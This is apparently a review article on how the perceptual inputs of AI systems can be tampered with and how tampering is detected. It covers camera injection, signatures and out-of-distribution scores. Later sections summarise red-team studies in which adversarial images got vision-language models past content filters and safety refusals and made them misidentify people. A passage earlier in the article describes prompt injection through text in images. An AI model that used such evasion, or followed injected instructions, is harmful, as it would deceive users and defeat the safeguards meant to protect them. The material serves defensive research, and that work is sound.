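# Can AI systems verify the integrity of their own perceptual inputs?

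## How the inputs of an AI system can be tampered with

An AI system that works with images, video or sound receives numbers that a sensor recorded and that other hardware and software then processed, stored and sent on. Input tampering is any deliberate change or substitution along that route that makes the input misrepresent what the sensor or source should have delivered. It is a risk for a bank that checks customers' faces over the internet, an insurer that assesses photographs of damaged cars, and anyone who lets an AI agent read web pages and act on what it finds there. Many of these systems now rely on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and answers in text.

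Input tampering is part of a broader problem that computer security calls integrity. In their August 2025 essay *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer divide integrity into four areas: input, processing, storage and context. They define input integrity as the quality and authenticity of the data that enters a system. To protect it, they recommend authenticating sources, cryptographically signing sensor data, and using several different input channels that can be checked against each other.

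Their examples include the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automated flight control repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty sensor data, with no attacker involved. They also include prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in content that a model reads, so that the model obeys them instead of its user. The difference matters for defence because an attacker, unlike a broken sensor, adapts to get past a check.

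### The path from the scene to the model

An attacker can deceive a camera without access to the device by staging the scene, wearing a mask, or holding up a print in front of the lens. Photographing or filming a screen or a print, so that a real sensor records a false scene, is called recapture. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets rules for checking people's identities online, defines a "presentation attack" in its *Glossary* as presenting something to a biometric sensor in order to interfere with the system behind it.

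The sensor is the next place where inputs can be tampered with. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes its main parts: a transducer that turns the physical stimulus into a weak electrical signal, circuits that amplify, filter and digitise that signal, and an interface that passes on the resulting numbers. It defines a sensor as having integrity when its measurement correctly reflects the quantity it was built to measure. But real components also respond to stimuli they weren't designed to detect, so a modulated laser can make a microphone record a voice command that nobody spoke. Cameras are similarly vulnerable to visible light, which *GhostImage* (2020) exploited, and to radio signals. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) held an antenna near a camera's cable and produced coloured bands across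 the picture, which cut the share of objects that one detection program found from 72% to 51%.

The sensor's readings then travel to a processor inside the same device, typically over a connection called MIPI CSI-2. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) points out that this link, in its standard form, has neither encryption nor authentication. Shops sell adapters that convert an ordinary computer's video output into a valid signal for the link. An attacker can therefore replace the camera with a laptop playing a generated video, and the processor has no way to detect the swap.

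At the processing stage, software turns the raw readings into a viewable picture by removing noise and sharpening edges. Manufacturers have begun to use neural networks for this, and *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, 2026) warns that these can add content that was never in the scene. The addition is usually crisper texture, but with AI-based zoom or low-light enhancement it can change what the picture means. This happens without anyone tampering with the image, and the photographer may not know about it.

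An attacker can replace the whole video feed where the finished frames reach an application, without touching any hardware. A virtual camera is a program that the operating system lists as a camera and delivers whatever video its user chooses. For *Virtual camera detection* (2025), Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues gathered 2,812 sessions in which people attacked a remote face check this way. Some played prepared images or videos of the victim, while others filmed themselves and swapped in the victim's face in real time. The researchers could not identify the program used in 2,078 of the sessions, often because the attacker had renamed the virtual camera to something innocent like "front" or "back".

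NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) use the term "injection attack" for forged media that enters between the point of capture and the component that examines it. In a presentation attack, the forgery is shown to a real camera, often on a screen, and the camera can record the screen's glare and flatness. Injected video bypasses the camera, so a check that looks for signs of a screen won't detect it.

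Once a picture is stored on a disk or sent over a network, an attacker can edit the file, including its metadata. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), notes that ordinary photo metadata, such as the date and camera model in the Exif format, has no protection against editing.

Before a model can use a picture, software usually resizes it, and an encoder converts it into the lists of numbers the model computes with. Attackers can exploit both steps. Shrinking a picture discards most of its detail, so someone who knows the resizing method can build a large image that looks harmless at full size but shows something else when shrunk. The encoder is vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, often in ways people cannot see, so that a model misreads them.

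Finally, an attacker can put words into the image. An instruction on a poster, or in pale grey letters on a white page, reaches a VLM through the same channel as everything else in the image. In *The Age of Integrity* (Schneier on Security), Schneier groups this attack with the small stickers that researchers put on road signs to fool driving systems. He says both work because the model cannot distinguish legitimate data from malicious input.

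### Four questions in one

The question "Is this input genuine?" contains at least four separate questions, and it is easy to mistake a good answer to one for an answer to another.

- Is the data unchanged since some moment?
- Did a real sensor record it?
- Was the scene what it appears to be?
- Does the model perceive what a person would?

Suppose someone generates a picture of a flooded street, displays it on a good monitor, and photographs the monitor with a camera that digitally signs every picture it takes. The file is exactly what the camera wrote, and the camera's sensor recorded real light. A VLM that describes the picture will report a flood, even though none occurred. Most people would too, so the model's perception is not at fault.

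*On-Device Watermarking* (2025) calls photographing a screen or print a potential major flaw in schemes that mark pictures at the moment of capture. It proposes storing depth measurements with each picture, which could reveal the flat surface of a monitor, or training a model to recognise photographs of screens and prints. That should be a much narrower task than recognising anything a generator might produce.

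Other kinds of tampering fail elsewhere:

| Tampering | Unchanged? | Real sensor? | Scene as it appears? | Model perceives what a person would? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a screen showing a generated picture | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Generated video from a virtual camera | yes, counted from the injection | no | there was no scene | yes |
| Photograph edited after capture | no | yes, for the original | no | yes |
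| Stickers on a road sign | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Imperceptible change to a stored file | no | yes, for the original | yes | no |

The virtual camera's row shows why the question about change includes the words "since some moment". If that moment comes after the forged video has entered the system, the video passes the check, and careful handling afterwards won't reveal the forgery.

Text in a picture doesn't fit the scheme well. The poster may be real and honestly photographed, and the model may read the same words a passer-by would, but the model then mistakenly treats them as an order. The answer to all four questions could be "yes" and the system could still do what the poster's author wanted.

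An input can fail an integrity check without an attack. A messaging service that compresses a photograph changes the data, though the picture still shows what it showed before. The AI-based zoom that Masud describes gets at least some details of the scene wrong, though nobody intends to deceive.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Cryptography deals with the question about change. Its basic tool, the hash function, turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits for the widely used function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string. A file that differs in one pixel gives a string that looks unrelated, and a secure hash function leaves nobody a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. So anyone with a trustworthy copy of the original hash can check whether a file is still the original. (Young and colleagues call this hard hashing.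 They set it apart from soft hashing, which tolerates small edits on purpose so that it can find near-copies, and which for the same reason cannot prove that nothing changed.)

The weak point is the trustworthy copy. Whoever replaces a file can compute a new hash and replace that as well. A digital signature closes this gap with a pair of keys: the signer keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. If *m* is the file and *H* the hash function, the signer computes

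*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*))

and sends *s* along with the file. The recipient, who holds some file *m′*, runs

Verify(public key, *H*(*m′*), *s*)

which succeeds if *m′* is the file that the signer signed. As long as the signature scheme holds and the private key stays secret, an attacker cannot produce a valid *s* for a file of his own. He can still use an old one. NIST's definition of a digital signature expressly leaves out protection against replay, and a signed recording of an empty corridor remains validly signed when a burglar plays it again the next night.

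The recipient also has to know whose public key it is. A certificate authority provides this information in a certificate, a document signed with the authority's own private key that links a name or other identifier to a public key. The recipient then needs to trust only a fairly short list of authorities and doesn't need a list of every camera.

Together, these tools establish that the holder of a particular key signed exactly this file. Young and colleagues note that this does not prove the content is true, and that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. An honest signer can also sign false content, a problem Jang calls "garbage in, gospel out". If an attacker uses Jang's adapter to feed generated video into a phone running a signing application, the phone will produce a valid signature for a scene that never existed.

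### Detectors and their two error rates

A signature check either succeeds or fails, but most other checks produce a score, and the operator has to choose the threshold above which the system flags an input. The detection rate is the share of tampered inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine inputs that it flags wrongly. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates, so neither means much alone. For example, a detector that flags every input has a detection rate of 100%, but its false positive rate is also 100%.

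NIST's guidelines allow software that checks photographed identity documents to accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. Compliant software could therefore reject the documents of up to 100 in every 1,000 honest applicants. The share of rejected documents that are actually forged also depends on how common forgeries are among all the documents submitted.

Both rates are also specific to the test that produced them. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, can push the detection rate far below the published figure. Young and colleagues cite research in which attacks reduced the share of deepfakes that detectors caught to below 70%, and in some cases below 30%.

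### Whether the model should be the judge

Detectors and signatures draw on different kinds of evidence. Some evidence is in the content itself, such as the noise pattern of a sensor, traces of compression, a shadow that falls the wrong way, or a watermark, which is a signal deliberately embedded in the pixels or sound. Other evidence accompanies the content, such as a signature, the date in the metadata, or the reading of a second sensor. Much of it concerns provenance. C2PA (2025), the coalition behind a widely adopted standard for signed media files, defines provenance as the facts about the history of a piece of digital content.

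Evidence of an image's authenticity is hard to lose if it is in the pixels, but anyone who fabricates the image also fabricates that evidence. Evidence attached to the file, such as a signature, can depend on a secret that the attacker lacks, making it harder to forge, but it is easily lost. Taking a screenshot removes a signature, and some social media sites remove it during upload, according to Young and colleagues. A missing signature is therefore almost no evidence of tampering.

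Researchers disagree about how far to rely on the model that receives an input, or on another model that examines the same pixels, to judge whether the input is genuine. This approach is attractive because the model already has the picture, has learned from many others what ordinary scenes look like, and needs no cooperation from camera makers. However, an attacker who controls the input controls all the evidence the model has. Schneier, who thinks that models cannot separate good data from bad, calls for research into verifiable sensors. Jang dismisses classifiers that detect synthetic media because they will probably lose an arms race with the generators, partly because some generators are trained against such a classifier.

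Young and colleagues would rely mainly on signatures and keep detectors as an additional defence. They regard a signature on the original file as the only trustworthy protection against the claim that a real image is fake. Detectors are still needed, in their view, because capable attackers will strip or undermine signatures and watermarks, and malicious content from open-source generators will not carry any. They also see a paradox in relying on detectors, because people trust a better detector more, so it does more harm when it misses a forgery.

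NIST's guidelines for remote identity proofing require both kinds of check. Providers must take technical steps to gain confidence that a genuine sensor produced the media, such as looking for virtual cameras, and must also analyse the media for signs of manipulation, preferably with people reviewing the results. The photograph of the flooded street is a good argument for requiring analysis, because its signature is valid and the deception can be detected only by examining the picture or measuring the depth of the scene. A generated video fed through a virtual camera may contain no detectable signs of manipulation, in which case the only clue is that no physical camera recorded it.

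## Out-of-distribution detection: flagging inputs unlike the training data

The most general check that looks only at an input's content is to compare it with the model's training data. An input unlike that data is out-of-distribution (OOD), whether or not anyone tampered with it. Its subject may be new, as when a model trained only on cats and dogs receives a picture of an aeroplane, which is called a semantic shift. There may also be a covariate shift, where a familiar subject looks different, as when a hospital buys a new scanner.

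Out-of-distribution detection is attractive as a tamper check because it needs no examples of tampering, and many versions work on a model already in use. The detector scores each input by how much it differs from the training data.

### Three scores and a threshold

Most of the standard scores come from classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. For an input *x*, a classifier computes one raw number per class, the logit *z_i*, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

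*p_i* = exp(*z_i*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j*)

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability:

MSP(*x*) = max_i *p_i*

A low top probability suggests a strange input, but the probability is misleading if taken at face value. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. Real digits usually scored even higher, so comparing scores still worked. A randomly chosen digit outscored a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. That 90% is the AUROC, a common measure of detectors that doesn't depend on the threshold. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

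Softmax discards some information, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps their overall size:

*E*(*x*) = −log Σ_i exp(*z_i*)

Here a higher energy means the input is less like the training data. If a three-class classifier outputs logits of 8, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 2,981, 2.7 and 1, which add up to about 2,985. The top probability is 2,981/2,985, or 0.999, and the energy is −log 2,985, or −8.0. The table shows two more inputs.

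| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0 | 0.999 | −8.0 |
| 2, 1.5, 1.2 | 0.49 | −2.7 |
| 3, −4, −5 | 0.999 | −3.0 |

Both scores rate the input with logits 2, 1.5 and 1.2 as stranger than the one with 8, 1 and 0. The bottom row is the top row with 5 subtracted from every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the energy by 5. Only the energy score can therefore separate these two inputs. In a similar real example from Liu and colleagues, an ordinary photograph had a top probability of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while a picture of a house number had a top probability of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11.

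A third score looks inside the network. Just before the logits, a classifier represents each input as a list of numbers called features, *f*(*x*). Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average features *μ_c* of the training images in each class *c*, and a single covariance matrix *Σ* that records how features vary around those averages. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

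*M*(*x*) = max_c −(*f*(*x*) − *μ_c*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ_c*)

The inverse covariance matrix gives more weight to deviations in features that vary little across the training images. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. A deviation of 2 from the mean adds 2²/4 = 1 to the squared distance if it is in the first feature, and 2²/0.25 = 16 if it is in the second.

The operator sets the threshold using only ordinary data, for example by scoring 10,000 genuine inputs and choosing the threshold that 95% of them pass. This sets the false positive rate at 5% as long as conditions stay the same. The detection rate can't be set this way because it depends on inputs nobody has seen yet and varies by type of unfamiliar input.

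(The literature's usual measure, FPR95, invites confusion. It counts ordinary inputs as the "positives", so it is the share of OOD inputs that pass when 95% of ordinary ones do. An FPR95 of 60% is a detection rate of 40% at a false positive rate of 5%. The figures below are all detection rates, with a 5% false positive rate unless another is given.)

On a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, Liu and colleagues raised the average detection rate over six OOD datasets from 49% with the softmax score to 67% with the energy score. Lee and colleagues tested a different network, trained on the same photographs, with pictures of house numbers. They detected 32% of these pictures with the softmax score, 55% with the plain Mahalanobis score, and 96% with the Mahalanobis score when they also adjusted each input slightly and combined scores from several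 layers.

### Why likelihood failed as a test

A classifier learns only what separates its classes, whereas a generative model learns what the training images as a whole are like. Many generative models can assign any image a probability density *p*(*x*), called its likelihood, so flagging images with a low likelihood seemed like the principled way to find those unlike the training data.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that it could fail completely. They used Glow, a model of a type called a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible function *f* that turns an image into a point *z* from a simple distribution, which makes the density exact:

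log *p*(*x*) = log *p_z*(*f*(*x*)) + log |det ∂*f*/∂*x*|

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihood to house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension and the photographs 3.46, where a lower number means a likelier image. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that rejected images below a likelihood threshold would therefore have rejected the CIFAR-10 photographs first.

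A model trained on pictures of clothing also assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing, and two other types of generative model showed the same behaviour. The effect ran in only one direction, as a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the second term of the formula, which measures how *f* stretches space. But flows in which that term is constant also failed, and the researchers traced the gap in those flows to the means and variances of the two datasets.

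Several other explanations followed. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) pointed out that the densest region of a distribution need not be where its samples lie. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at zero, yet almost every sample lies about √3,072 ≈ 55 units away. A point at zero would therefore have the highest possible likelihood but be unlike almost every sample. They proposed testing whether an input's likelihood is typical, so an input can be flagged because its likelihood is too high.

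Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attributed detection failures to image simplicity. Simple images get high likelihoods whatever they show, so the researchers corrected each score with an estimate of the image's complexity. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, showed that flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which can be the same in images of house numbers and photographs of dogs, but learn little about what an image depicts.

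This still didn't explain why a model that assigns such high likelihoods to house numbers never generates one. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) argue that this happens because probability is density multiplied by volume. A density of 100 over an interval 0.0001 wide gives a probability of only 0.01. Simple images vary in fewer independent ways, so they can occupy a region so thin that the model almost never samples from it, even when the density there is high. Their detector accepts an input only if both its likelihood and the estimated number of independent directions of variation around it are high.

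These accounts are compatible, and each led to a helpful fix. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. They argue that even a perfect density model can fail to identify anomalies, because density depends on how the data are represented. For example, storing brightness on a logarithmic scale loses no information, but it changes the densities of different images by different factors and can reverse their ranking.

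Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that detection requires comparing *p*(*x*), the density of the ordinary data, with the density of the strange data, which can't be worked out from *p*(*x*) alone. Suppose ordinary values cluster around 0 and strange ones around 2, with equal spread. The correct model of the ordinary data flags values far from 0 on either side, including −2, even though a value there almost never comes from the strange cluster. A badly wrong model centred far to the left would flag values purely by how far right they lie, which is the best possible test in this case.

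*Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes generative models as weaker than dedicated classifier-type models at out-of-distribution detection. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, restored the expected order by distorting each input more strongly the less it resembled a stored collection of ordinary images. The order stayed correct even when the flow received only noise instead of the image, which suggests that much of the correction comes from the comparison with the stored images.

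### When detection cannot be learned

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) uses the theory of probably approximately correct learning to examine whether a better method could avoid these failures. Roughly, a task is learnable in this sense if some algorithm, given enough training data, gets close to the lowest achievable error with high probability for every distribution in a specified class. OOD detection is difficult because the training data contain only in-distribution inputs, while the error also depends on how the detector handles out-of-distribution ones.

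A detector for a loading-dock camera might be trained on pictures taken mostly in daylight and occasionally at dusk. If the out-of-distribution inputs it later receives are pictures of some other building, the best detector would accept dusk pictures, but if they are mostly dusk pictures from elsewhere, the best detector may have to reject dusk pictures. The training data are identical in both cases, so the algorithm must return the same detector, which cannot be close to the best in both.

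Fang and colleagues derive a necessary condition for learning out-of-distribution detection, and use it to prove that detection cannot be learned in several settings, including some where ordinary and out-of-distribution inputs overlap. They also identify practical settings where it can be learned. Whether it can be learned depends on how much one may assume in advance about the out-of-distribution inputs.

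Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more hopeful result by relaxing the definition of learnability. The strict definition requires a single amount of training data that suffices for every distribution in the class. If the amount can depend on the distribution, several of the negative results become positive. This helps an engineer worried about snow or a dirty lens more than one worried about an attacker, because the attacker chooses the strange inputs and the defender must decide how much data is enough without knowing that choice.

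### Where detection stands in 2025 and 2026

Current benchmarks group out-of-distribution inputs by how similar they are to the training data. For a classifier trained on the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset, *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) counts pictures of natural species, scenes and surface textures as "far" and pictures of things visually or semantically similar to the training categories as "near". Its hardest tests require a detector to distinguish one subset of ImageNet from another.

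The most informative recent test for this question used images from a food-sorting machine. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed more than 3.1 million falling objects in 444 classes and compared 22 detection methods. The near out-of-distribution inputs were other foods, and the far ones were objects such as glass and stones. The test also included unrelated photographs from public datasets and synthetic images representing camera failure, corrupted data and transmission errors. The best method, GRAM, flags inputs that produce unusual correlations among the activations in the network's intermediate layers.

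| Detection rate at a 5% false positive rate | Other foods | Non-food objects | Unrelated photographs | Synthetic faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 64% | 80% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 52% | 63% | 80% | 76% |
| Energy | 40% | 51% | 44% | 46% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 31% | 39% | 43% | 38% |

An operator unwilling to throw away 5% of good almonds would want a stricter threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, GRAM detected 98% of the synthetic faults but only 45% of the other foods and 63% of the non-food objects. Even at a 5% false positive rate, it missed 58% of cigarette butts and 91% of wood pellets when used with one network trained on almonds. Larger networks gave no clear advantage. The ranking of methods may not carry over to other settings, because Krumpl and colleagues found that methods based on internal features have an advantage on the uniform images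 of a sorting machine.

Li and colleagues think such errors will persist, because softmax and energy scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to assign, rather than whether the input is unlike the training data. A genuine photograph of a dog and a bicycle makes a classifier unsure, while a network that learned only the few cues separating dogs from cats can confidently label an aeroplane a dog. Across 14 ImageNet models, scores based on logits detected fewer than 40% of OOD images on average.

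Methods that measure distances between features have a related weakness, since training doesn't push a network to learn features that don't help separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 54%, barely better than guessing.

Larger models and more pretraining data improve detection, but slowly. To find the limit for any detector using a given set of features, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on both ordinary images and the out-of-distribution images that a real detector would not have seen. Even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, this classifier fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult ImageNet test.

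Another common remedy is to show the network strange examples during training. Liu and colleagues reached an average detection rate of 97% on their small-image tests this way. But Li and colleagues found that a related technique lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects with a changed appearance. They also found that adding a "strange" class worked only when the strange inputs in training resembled those in the test.

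Many newer detectors use CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. They compare the picture with the names of the ordinary classes and flag it if it matches none of them well. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an average detection rate of 57% for a basic version on four far datasets. A refined version in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) detected 82% of texture images but only 39% of images in NINCO, a near dataset. *COOkeD* (2025) describes the same gap between near and far inputs, and in its hardest case none of the existing CLIP-based methods exceeded an AUROC of 70%.

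Conversational vision-language models detect far inputs very well. The method in *Vision Also You Need* (2026) queries such a model over several rounds. It detected about 96% of far inputs on average, with an AUROC of 99.6%. With the full list of 1,000 ImageNet categories, however, its reported gains over an earlier method were below one percentage point.

All these tests assume a fixed list of ordinary classes, and a general-purpose VLM has none. It is trained on an enormous collection of images and text that its developer usually keeps private, so outsiders can't tell which inputs are unlike its training data. For this reason, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, call the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs ill-defined. They look for objects that have little to do with the main scene or appear in an unusual form, and count an object as hard if two separate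 models both score it as a poor match for the image.

They then asked ten VLMs whether each object was present. GPT-4o answered 92% of questions correctly on ordinary pairs of picture and object and 65% on the hard ones, and most other models also lost 20 to 30 percentage points. The models are now old, and the benchmark tests how well models cope with strange inputs, not whether they can flag them. It is still relevant to tampering because the hard pictures are genuine photographs of streets and everyday scenes.

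### Strangeness as a sign of tampering

An input can be strange, tampered with, both, or neither. For example, a security camera in an office corridor might have a detector trained on several months of its footage.

| | Genuine | Tampered |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | Live view of the corridor: passes, correctly | Replay of last night's recording, or a well-made fake: passes, wrongly |
| **Strange** | Smoke, a new carpet, a bird indoors: flagged, though nobody tampered | Noise, scrambled frames, a feed from another building: flagged, correctly |

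No improvement in the score would let the detector catch the replay, because the detector computes the score from the picture alone and identical frames get identical scores. If the threshold flags 5% of genuine frames, it also flags about 5% of frames replayed at random from the same footage. The detection rate therefore equals the false positive rate, and the AUROC is 50%. An attacker who saves and replays only frames that have already passed is detected even less often.

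A well-made fake may contain traces that a forensic tool could find but a general OOD score will often miss. Designers train classifiers to ignore noise, compression and small changes in appearance, so that they still recognize a dog in a grainy photograph. Li and colleagues point out that this training conflicts with using the same outputs to detect those changes. In the forged sessions that Kurmankhojayev and colleagues collected, a virtual camera supplied the victim's face, which is roughly the input a face check is designed to receive. The photographed monitor with the flooded street is a similar case, since a model trained on news pictures has learned from many images of real floods.

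Strange but genuine inputs cause the opposite error, false alarms, and they can easily outnumber the attacks. Suppose the corridor camera delivers 10,000 frames, of which five are crude forgeries and five are replays, and the threshold flags 1% of genuine frames. The operator gets about 100 false alarms, probably all five crude forgeries, and most likely none of the replays, so roughly one alarm in 20 is tampering. If someone changes the light bulbs, false alarms increase and that share falls further until the operator collects new footage and sets a new threshold.

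The method is still useful against some faults. In tests by Krumpl and colleagues, GRAM flagged nearly all of the synthetic faults, which included random noise, stripes and frames of a single colour. The maximum softmax probability missed most of them, so the choice of score matters a great deal. A dead sensor, a damaged cable or an attacker who injects the wrong kind of picture can produce similar inputs. The coloured bands that Zhang and colleagues produced with an antenna might well be detectable too, although a network that has learned to tolerate odd colours could miss them.

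Out-of-distribution detection also reveals when the model is working outside the conditions it was trained on. The model's answers are then less reliable, whatever the cause, and the system can stop or ask a person to check the input. To avoid detection, an attacker has to supply a plausible input, which takes more skill than jamming the camera, or make a change so small that a person would still see an ordinary picture.

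## Detecting adversarial perturbations, and how attackers adapt

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) define an adversarial example as an image *x′* that is close to an ordinary image *x* but that the classifier labels differently. An attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

The distance between two images can be measured as L₂ distance, the ordinary Euclidean distance between their lists of pixel values, or as L∞ distance, the largest change to any single value. Image files usually store each colour value as a number from 0 to 255, so an L∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to 8 in either direction. A person may see faint grain or nothing at all, but the changes all push the model's output the same way, and together they can change its answer.

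### Why an attack on one model works on another

An attacker can find such a change efficiently by computing how the model's output responds to each pixel value. This requires the model's internal parameters, which companies such as OpenAI and Google keep secret for their main models. But an image built to fool one model often fools others too, a property called transferability, so the attacker can build the image using a public model and send it to a closed one.

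Attacks often transfer between models, probably because the models learn similar representations. Encoders trained on large collections of captioned pictures tend to assign similar numbers to similar things, so a change that moves a picture of a cheap watch towards luxury watches in one encoder will often do the same in another.

An experiment in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) supports this explanation. The researchers adjusted random noise until public encoders matched it to the words "Elon Musk is smoking". A figure resembling Musk with a cigarette became visible in the noise, along with fragments of the words. Given this image, Grok, a closed model, generated a realistic picture of Musk smoking. The adjustments had encoded the concept itself, which any model with a similar representation could pick up. Images optimised to make a model break its rules transfer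 to other models much less reliably than images that make it misperceive something.

### The ETH Zurich study

That paper, which Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues at ETH Zurich published in May 2026, mainly tests how much damage such images can do. The researchers attacked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick using only public encoders and techniques known for about a decade. They demonstrated four kinds of misuse: spreading false claims and dangerous advice, misidentifying people, getting past content filters, and manipulating product recommendations.

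For the first kind, they altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 landing, and asked each model five times whether each picture was authentic. For the second, they altered photographs of ten public figures to make each person resemble each of the other nine in turn, which gave 90 images.

| Model | Real event called fake | Identified as the intended wrong person | Not identified as the right person |
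|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 100% | 22% | 84% |
| Grok 4.2 | 98% | 54% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | refuses to identify people | refuses to identify people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68% | 36% | 96% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48% | 49% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38% | refuses to identify people | refuses to identify people |

(The Gemini row combines two versions, an image-generating one for the events and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the people.)

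In the content-filter tests, three image-generating models refused to edit any of ten explicit pictures. After the researchers altered the pictures, the same models accepted 70% to 100% of the requests, depending on the model and the type of alteration. Two commercial nudity detectors also classified the altered pictures as harmless. In two further tests, of rules protecting women and public figures, models accepted 81% and 86% of requests they had always refused for the unaltered pictures. Across the identity and filter tests, the attacks' success rates ranged from 22% to 100%.

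The other cases are single demonstrations. Grok endorsed eating a death cap, a deadly mushroom, because it misidentified the mushroom in the altered photograph as an edible oyster mushroom. Every model tested recommended a $50 watch over a $440 one after the researchers altered the picture of the cheaper watch.

In all these cases, the model gives an honest answer about an image that the user does not see. It hasn't broken a rule or followed a hidden instruction, so training it to be more honest or to refuse more harmful requests doesn't address the problem. Zhang and colleagues call the attack "authority laundering" because the user receives the attacker's falsehood as the assessment of a system they trust.

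The model's honesty also limits the attacker. If a model has access to the news, an attacker with complete control over what it perceives in an image still could not make it answer "Who died today?" with the name of a living celebrity, because no image would make that answer honest. But the attacker could post an image of a headline about an unnamed billionaire's death, altered so that the model perceives a photograph of Musk, and ask "Who is it?" The model would honestly answer "Musk", and readers would connect his name with the headline.

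The attacks have practical weaknesses too. Models read printed text well, so attacks on pictures of medicine boxes needed a perturbation limit of 32/255 instead of the usual 8/255. In long answers, models sometimes mentioned what they had wrongly perceived, which could alert an attentive user. At 4/255, attempts to pass one person off as another chosen person almost always failed, although that limit was enough to make most models disfavour an Apple Watch. The noise can also be visible to both people and models. Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed to recognise an original portrait and its altered copy as the same person, yet correctly identified the manipulated one when asked. This was easier than spotting manipulation in ordinary use, because the models had both pictures and the question implied that one was manipulated.

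Making a model wrong is much easier than making it wrong in a chosen way. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) showed this in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, using four small open VLMs whose encoders they could inspect. They made the description stop matching the picture in at least 93% of attempts. Making the model describe another, randomly chosen picture worked in at most 47% of attempts, and in about 2% for the most resistant model. This difference protects a shopping assistant better than a security camera, because a dishonest seller needs the model to see a particular product, while an intruder only needs it not to see a person.

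### Detectors that look for unstable readings

An adversarial image has to change the model's answer without changing much else. Many detectors therefore look for side effects, such as an answer that flips when the image shifts by a pixel, or one that is inconsistent with the model's other responses to the same image.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) combines both ideas. Its detector uses a CLIP-type model to compare each picture with 70 general phrases in seven groups, such as animals, vehicles and food. A picture of a ship should match several vehicle phrases fairly well, and phrases with related meanings should get related scores. A perturbation designed to change the label from "ship" to "frog" may disturb that pattern.

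The detector then repeats the comparison on three copies of the picture that have been slightly shifted, blurred or changed in contrast. Large changes in the scores are a further sign of tampering. The detector condenses the results of all these comparisons into 43 numbers, which a small neural network trained on genuine and adversarial pictures turns into one score.

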